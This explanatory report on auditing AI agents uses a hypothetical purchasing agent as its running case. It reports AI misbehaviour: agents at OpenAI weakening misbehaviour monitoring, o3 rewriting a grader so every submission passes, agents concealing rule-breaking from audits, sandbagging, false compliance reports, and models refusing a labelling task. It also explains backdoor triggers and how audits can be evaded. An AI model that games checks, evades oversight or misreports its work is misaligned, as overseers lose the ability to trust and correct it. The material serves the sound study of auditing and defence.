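LogiGear Magazine describes four studies in which testing all three-way combinations found roughly 90% of the bugs in each case. Those studies covered conventional software, and agents may fail in different patterns. Any four on-off conditions have 16 possible combinations, so 13 tests cannot cover them all. A reversal can also be correct, since a discount from the rival is a good reason to change the recommendation.

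### Phrases that nobody has listed

A covering array only covers conditions that somebody has listed. If the trigger is an unknown five-token phrase and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible phrases. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about ten billion years. Covering every combination of tokens in any three of the five positions would still take at least 125 trillion tests, and almost all the complete phrases would remain untested.

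The search is far easier if the phrase is already in the files. The auditor can have a program reword all 3,000 documents without changing any facts, then check whether the share of runs ending in "drop" changes. If it does, the auditor rewords only half of the documents, and keeps halving the group that contains the trigger. Twelve rounds will isolate one document in 3,000, because 2¹² is 4,096. With 20 runs in each round, the search costs $12,000. The method assumes that a single document is responsible, and a person has to check that the rewording didn't change that document's meaning.

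Some triggers are in the model rather than the files. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that triggers they had deliberately planted in models, which they called sleeper agents, remained after standard safety training. A trigger phrase planted this way may not appear in any document until someone uses it.

### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for such phrases without knowing either the phrase or what it makes the model do. The scanner relies on the tendency of these models to memorise the training examples that contained the trigger. It works in four stages:

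1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. These outputs often include fragments of the memorised examples.
2. It picks out strings of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by how the model responds.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates clearly changes the model's answers.

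The ranking combines three signals. The first is attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. A trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the two separately. Second, a trigger makes the output more predictable, which the scanner measures as a fall in entropy. Third, it makes the model unlikely to produce the words it normally would.

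The scanner requires the model's files but no further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 models with planted triggers, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean models.

| Models | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger produces a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Trigger produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but by the usual bound for zero observed errors, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model also came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

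The 47 models had only two different triggers. All 41 models in the first row shared one, and the remaining six shared the other. The experiment therefore shows that the scanner works on several kinds of model, but not that it would find 88% of other triggers. In three of the five misses in the first row, the scanner ranked a piece of the fixed reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

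The scanner often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger phrase. Many of the models responded to parts of their trigger, and in the smallest, a single token from it was enough about half the time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that worked but looked nothing like the original trigger. Models differed widely in how exact the trigger had to be, so an auditor can't count on an approximate one working.

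Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply and may miss other types of trigger, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed phrases, although a trigger can also depend on context. If the company in the invented case rents its model over the internet, it could not run the scanner, but it could ask the provider to do so. Even then, the scanner would probably miss an accidental trigger, such as a phrase in a supplier's letter that happens to mislead the agent, because the model has not memorised examples of it.

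*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, classifiers can contain hidden triggers that no efficient black-box test can find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a class of triggers that escapes this limit. If a model learned its trigger only from the labels of its training examples, an auditor who has the model's files and enough labelled examples of the trigger can reconstruct the condition. This would help after an incident, when investigators have examples, but it would not help an auditor who has none. Kaneko does not claim that access to the files is enough to obtain them.

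### When the trigger is the look of a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". This ability could undermine every experiment in an audit, because a rerun with a mocked email tool and a frozen database doesn't look exactly like live work. If the purchasing agent checked its sources carefully only when it recognised a test, the reruns would make it look more careful than it is.

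One way to measure this awareness is to count how often the model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during an experimental OpenAI training run. The samples came from tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, the run was part of training o3 to be more capable, before any safety training, and did not include alignment tests. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero.

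The same post describes a test that changed only the incentive. In both versions, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated. In the first, scoring above a threshold would stop the model's release, and in the second, scoring below it would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. The count therefore depends on what is at stake for the model and on whether it recognises a test.

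*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, while adding it made such behaviour less common. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

A low count of mentions doesn't prove that a model is unaware of being tested, because it may recognise a test without saying so. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. The same doubt applies to a drop reported by the news site Forkast, which says Apollo Research found mentions of alignment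 tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

Researchers can also ask the model directly whether a transcript came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five two-choice questions, such as whether the transcript came from a test suite or a live system. A transcript's score is the share of answers that identify it as a test.

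They summarise the scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest within its family. An advantage of AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if asking about tests raises a model's score for every transcript by the same amount.

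The result does depend on which model writes the transcripts and which questions are used. In a separate comparison, six models judged transcripts of real use that the same six had written. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and the writing model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Using one fixed set of questions for every model understated awareness by up to 0.08. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are only 0.06 apart, so either choice could change their order.

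Li and colleagues treat a model's answers when asked directly whether it is being tested as an upper limit on its awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that can recognise a test also may not think about tests in ordinary work. When OpenAI sampled real use, reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight or reward in only about 0.01% of conversations with its internal coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

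### Changing only the realism of the setting

To find out whether signs of a test affect a decision, the auditor should keep the task the same and change only how realistic the setting looks. This is difficult because the task itself may look like a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the task from the setting in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute. They had a model summarise the tasks in records of real coding work at the institute, and ran the same tasks in a simulator. They then showed each model a real transcript and a simulated one from its own runs, and asked which was the test.

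When the simulated and real tasks were the same kind of ordinary work, the simulated setting was hard to recognise: the best model correctly identified the test only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. All the models identified the test more often when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. A more realistic simulator cannot remove this difference, because models rarely meet such tasks in real use.

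Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of these research scenarios when it could reason first, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but warn that a model might behave well in tests and "await some other trigger".

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated tests more realistic. One AI model plays the user and the tools. It drafts several versions of each move, and a copy of the model under test criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. The researchers measured how often the tested model rated the simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one, which would be half the time if it couldn't tell them apart.

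| Model under test | Ordinary simulation | More realistic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Misbehaviour became more common in three of the models and less common in GPT-5.5. The experiment does not establish that the three had been behaving better because they recognised the test. The changes also made the tests follow their original instructions less closely, with longer conversations and less obvious temptations. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the ordinary version largely because of drastic actions such as emailing a regulator. It misbehaved less in the realistic version at least partly because the task no longer presented the situation that provoked those actions.

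A second technique runs the tested model inside the same harness that customers use. On coding tasks, this raised the realism figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the figures for the other four models stayed at 3% or lower. The improved simulations were therefore still easy to recognise.

For the purchasing agent, the auditor can hold the task fixed more easily, using the same 3,000 documents in both settings. In the plain setting, the mocked email tool answers instantly and the mailbox is otherwise empty. In the realistic one, replies take a plausible time and the mailbox contains ordinary unrelated messages. The auditor does 62 runs in each setting and first checks that the change worked by asking a separate copy of the model which of two transcripts comes from a test. If the copy can't tell the two settings apart, or recognises both as tests when it compares them with live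 work, finding the same share of "drop" in each would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in live use.

This agent chooses suppliers routinely, so the company can also compare its decisions in tests with its live ones. Suppose the company takes 40 recent live decisions and reruns each one twice in the test setting, with the same files and model version, for $4,000. If the agent treats tests and live work alike, a live decision should differ from a rerun about as often as the two reruns differ from each other. If the reruns disagree in 5 of the 40 cases but the live decision differs from the first rerun in 16, something about the test setting is changing the agent's decisions. The cause might be signs that the agent is being tested, or a practical difference such as the missing replies from suppliers. The auditor can find out by restoring the live conditions one at a time.

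## What the tests leave open and what other evidence adds

Suppose the hypothetical purchasing agent behaves the same way in tests and in live work, and its recommendation to drop supplier S survives every change the auditor tries. The company still can't be sure what the agent would do under untested conditions, and it doesn't know whether the agent's reasoning was valid or why it acted as it did.

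### Systems that pass the same tests

Xu and colleagues deliberately built pairs of systems that ordinary tests could not tell apart, but ordinary training can also produce such systems by accident. In the standard account of this problem, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data from the training setting but behave differently in other settings.

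One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose one disease has β = 0.30 and *D* = 5, and another has β = 0.15 and *D* = 20. Both grow at a rate of 0.10, so cases double about every seven days and the early counts don't show which disease is spreading. But at its peak, the first disease infects 6% of the population at once, while the second infects 30%.

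D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real systems. They trained an image classifier many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones. Copies of a system for detecting eye disease also differed on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

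Software tests leave similar gaps. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to working programs, five in each of 100 tasks, and kept a change only if the existing tests still passed. Each change altered documented behaviour. For example, a changed program might score answers by similarity in meaning when the documentation requires an exact match.

A model could also deliberately match another system's test results. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability. It proves that a model can imitate a weaker agent exactly if it draws every distinction that agent draws. An evaluator who sees only behaviour could not then tell the two apart. The evaluator can detect imperfect imitation only with an input that produces a difference the evaluator can notice. The proof does not show that any current model attempts such imitation.

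### Reasoning and motive

Different lines of reasoning can lead an agent to respond to a fact in the same way. If the purchasing agent becomes more inclined to drop S after late deliveries, it may have calculated the cost of the delays, or it may have a habit of recommending against any supplier whose file mentions lateness. To tell which, the auditor needs a case where the two would lead to different decisions, such as late deliveries of a part the company has a year's supply of. Each such case rules out some explanations, but others will still fit all the results.

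An agent's motives can remain unclear even to a developer that has the model's files. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), two agents at OpenAI weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour while doing ordinary engineering work. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents failed to understand why the monitoring mattered or had a tendency to evade it. To find out, it plans to run matched pairs of tests, resample how agents continue from the same point and examine activity inside the models.

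### When agents respond to the audit itself

An agent that expects an audit may hide its violations instead of avoiding them. Gans and Holden (2026) model this choice in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their model, the agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much to conceal.

In a simplified version, let *g* be what the agent gains by breaking the rules, *k* the cost of concealment to the agent, *p* the chance of an audit, *q* the chance that an audit detects the violation despite the concealment, and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rules is worthwhile for the agent if

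*g* − *k* − *p* × *q* × *F* > 0

for at least one way of concealing the violation, including not concealing it at all.

A hypothetical agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule and loses 20 if caught. An audit detects the violation 90% of the time if the agent hides nothing. The agent can cut the detection rate to 30% by giving up 2 points to alter its records.

| Chance of an audit | Payoff without hiding | Payoff with hiding | Agent's choice | Chance of being caught |
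|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 | 7.4 | Violate openly | 9% |
| 15% | 7.3 | 7.1 | Violate openly | 13.5% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.8 | Violate and hide | 6% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | Violate and hide | 15% |
| 100% | −8.0 | 2.0 | Violate and hide | 30% |

When the company raises the audit rate from 15% to 20%, it catches this agent less than half as often. A manager who saw only the number of detected violations might conclude that the agent had improved. Auditing 56% of runs would have been enough to deter the agent if it had no option to hide, but because it does, even auditing every run fails to deter it.

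A larger penalty can solve this. If *F* is 2,700 points, auditing 1% of runs makes both kinds of violation unprofitable. An employer can't threaten a person with a penalty of any size, because people have limited wealth and can refuse the job. But an AI developer writes the agent's training objective and can choose the penalty. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

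- Evidence of the violation survives concealment. If the agent could erase all evidence for 6 points, breaking the rule would leave it 4 points ahead whatever the audit rate or penalty.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether it will face an audit. If it could find out for 1 point and then violate only when safe, the company would have to audit at least 90% of runs, however large the penalty.
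- The penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

When an agent can easily erase the evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or the violation less rewarding. One option is to give the agent credit for stopping when no authorised solution exists. If the hypothetical agent earned 5 points for stopping, it would gain only 5 more by breaking the rule, which is less than the 6 points it would lose by erasing the evidence. With the original penalty of 20 points, auditing half the runs would then deter the other two violations.

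Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, but disqualification could only take away credit for the task, so cheating was never worse for them than stopping. Those that believed they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so the conditions that failed were the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw, both of which OpenAI controlled.

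The paper is new and has not been peer reviewed. It also assumes that agents weigh penalties correctly, and Gans and Holden concede that writing a penalty into an agent's objective may not change which action the agent prefers. A company that rents its agent can't write the objective, but it can store the logs where the agent can't reach them and choose which runs to audit only after they finish.

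*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) also models the incident and considers honeytokens, which are pieces of false information, such as fake passwords, that alert defenders when someone uses them. Honeytokens can make detection seem more likely to an agent. However, the model treats the perceived chance of detection as known and constant, so it can't show how an agent would behave if it were unsure whether such traps existed.

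Clear instructions may prevent more cheating than the threat of an audit. In the coding experiments of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents could pass tests by breaking the specification, for instance by writing code that treated the test cases specially. In the preregistered experiment, a threat of review deterred one of the models, but a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. This is stronger evidence about agents that misjudge what their instructions allow than about agents that know the rule and have a strong incentive to break it.

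### AI readers and false alarms

Agents may conceal violations, so an auditor will want to check transcripts for signs of concealment, and long transcripts usually require an AI reader. Hall and Thompson measured how well such readers work by rerunning METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The tests used MALT, a set of agent transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest readers caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to raise a score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

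In one case, OpenAI's o3 was solving a programming problem when it discovered that it shared a software library with the grader, and it changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Its written reasoning described the plan, and every AI reader classified the run as reward hacking. The sandbagging cases were less natural, because METR typically produced them by instructing a model to sabotage a task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. The 80% figure may therefore not apply to a model that sandbags without instructions.

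Even an accurate reader produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, and a reader flags 95% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. It flags 95 bad runs and 495 good ones, so only 16% of its 590 flags are right. If a person needs two hours to check each flag, checking them all takes 1,180 hours.

A second AI reader would help if its mistakes were independent of the first reader's. If both had the rates above and the company checked only runs that both flagged, about 78% of the flags would be right, though the pair would miss 10% of the bad runs instead of 5%. But the same passage may mislead both readers, and a second reader that always made the same mistakes as the first would add nothing. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning from the Hugging Face investigation that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was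 reviewing.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study regulators that use AI to monitor firms. They find that when people must review the flags and have little time, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. A partial investment in AI monitoring can then produce a backlog instead of deterring violations.

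Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects the share of flagged runs for the reader's errors:

share of bad runs = (share flagged − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%)

In the example, the reader flags 5.9% of runs, and the formula correctly estimates that 1% involve misbehaviour. When misbehaviour is rare, though, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were actually 6% rather than the assumed 5%, the reader would flag 6.9% of runs and the formula would give 2.1%, about twice the true figure. A company should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own transcripts before relying on the estimate.

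Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, though Hall and Thompson suspect they would have complied under different instructions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) warns that a model with safety training may be unable to assess transcripts with harmful content. To cut costs, it uses a gate, a filter that calls the AI reader only when needed. In two simulated systems, the gate and reader together caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

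### Finding the decisions a person should check

An AI reader can also point out choices that deserve human attention even if nothing is wrong with them. For example, an agent may have good reason to drop incomplete records from an analysis, but this changes which people the results describe. The method from Sun and colleagues is meant to find such choices, and it keeps a reference to the original text so the user can check each one.

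One test of the method used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The models had only the record from before the objection. With the method, the best models cited at least one piece of the relevant evidence in 61% of sessions, compared with 55% or less without it. However, one model found relevant evidence more often with the method but described the decision slightly less well.

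The task was harder in longer sessions. Without the method, three models on average found relevant evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. The sessions averaged 54,000 tokens, while the invented purchasing run has about 4 million, roughly 74 times as many. The method helped at every length tested, but nobody knows how well it would work on a run that long.

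A monitor that sees only the transcript also can't point to something the agent never read. In the supplier case, the agent never opened the inspector's letter in the runs that dropped S, so no transcript of those runs would have led a monitor to it.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the decision

Much of a transcript is the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may omit what drove the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents' reports can also conceal failures. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* measured such concealment in its coding experiments, where 22% of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. 33% of solutions disguised a special case as a general rule.

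Written reasoning is more reliable for some tasks than for others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can solve some tasks only if certain content appears in its reasoning. The purchasing agent probably can't add up years of delivery costs without writing down intermediate results, but it could favour a familiar supplier without mentioning it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

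An auditor can test for omissions by adding an influence and checking whether the agent mentions it. In the invented case, the auditor adds a note that the buyer is a friend of S's sales manager. The agent keeps S in 25 of 62 runs with the note, compared with 6 of 62 without it, so the note probably accounts for about 19 of the 25. The agent mentions the friendship as a reason in only 4 of those 25 transcripts and gives other plausible reasons in the remaining 21. The note therefore probably changed the recommendation in about 15 runs where the agent didn't mention the friendship, and an auditor who read only those transcripts would have missed its influence.

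The result would show that an agent's failure to mention a reason is poor evidence that the reason had no influence. It would not prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A reason the agent does give is also worth testing, because the agent may have added it after settling on the recommendation.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that developers should build AI systems from reasoning steps that people understand, and supervise those steps directly instead of rewarding only final results. Their case is strongest where results arrive late or not at all, as with the decision about S. They also argue that a system trained only on results is more likely to find ways to raise its score without doing what people want.

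A study of school maths problems by Uesato and colleagues (2022) gives this argument some support. Grading only the final answers produced about as many correct answers as grading each step, but getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. A company that has to defend the reasoning would therefore benefit from supervising the steps, though one that cares only about the answer might see little benefit.

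The strongest objection to supervising an agent's reasoning is that a supervisor can reward only the steps that look good. Training an agent to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes, citing Baker and colleagues (2025). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds the risk that agents will communicate in secret codes if their overseer's rules conflict with their goals. Supervision could then produce an agent whose reasoning reads well but no longer shows how it decides.

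This is a serious objection to using written reasoning as a training signal. It is a weaker objection to reading that reasoning in an audit, provided the developer doesn't train the agent on what the auditors find. Some steps can also be checked without relying on the written reasoning. For example, a supervisor who rewards the agent for looking up a price in the current contract can confirm the lookup in the harness's log.

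### Access to the model's internals

If behaviour and written reasoning can both mislead, the auditor may need to look inside the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue for white-box access, meaning the ability to inspect and modify the model's internal parameters and activity. An auditor with this access can calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output, and can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They would also give auditors information from outside the model, such as its training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results. To protect trade secrets, they suggest letting auditors work through restricted software interfaces or in secure facilities.

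Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum for any audit. They think it reasonably balances trade secrets, privacy, efficiency and the need for standard procedures. They would grant further access depending on what the audit has to establish.

These positions conflict less than their wording suggests, because a minimum can still be insufficient for some claims. The company only needs to rerun the agent to learn whether the recommendation about S depends on the March report. But black-box tests can't rule out a planted trigger, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that such triggers can escape every efficient test of this kind. No behavioural test can expose perfect sandbagging either. The remaining disagreement is about whether auditors should have to justify asking for more access or developers should have to justify refusing it.

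Evidence from inside the model can also be wrong. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects a property, such as an intention to deceive, from the model's internal activity, though not always correctly. Researchers train it on labelled examples, which may not resemble the cases that matter. When deception is rare, most flags from a probe with a 5% false-alarm rate would be wrong, as they would be with an AI reader.

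### Reasons for the people affected

People affected by a decision may want reasons for it, as well as evidence about what it depended on. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems undermine accountability when nobody can monitor their reasoning, and that developers should not gain capability by making their systems harder to scrutinise. The paper opens with incidents from that summer, in which agents from several companies broke into outside systems and one agent sent a false tip to a police department.

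The argument also applies to ordinary decisions. Suppose a lender refuses a loan, and its tests show that the system would have approved the applicant if her income had been $3,000 higher. She learns what to change, but not why the lender considers her present income too low, so she can't easily argue that it has misjudged her costs. If she can see that the system assumed she pays rent, she can reply that she owns her home. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would not necessarily entitle her to that reasoning.

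But if the written reasoning doesn't reflect what drove the decision, showing it to her could make matters worse, because she might spend months disproving a reason that had no influence. The lender should therefore test the reasons it gives. If it says it refused her because of two late payments, it can remove them from a copy of her file and rerun the system several times. If the system still refuses her in nearly every run, the late payments were not necessary for the refusal, and the lender should give her a fuller explanation.

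A person can also take responsibility for the reasons. In the supplier case, the company could require a buyer to justify dropping S using the original documents, not the agent's summary. The buyer would have to check whether the March report was still valid, and a call to the inspector would show that it wasn't. The buyer's account would not explain what the agent did, but it would give S reasons that someone at the company had checked and could defend.
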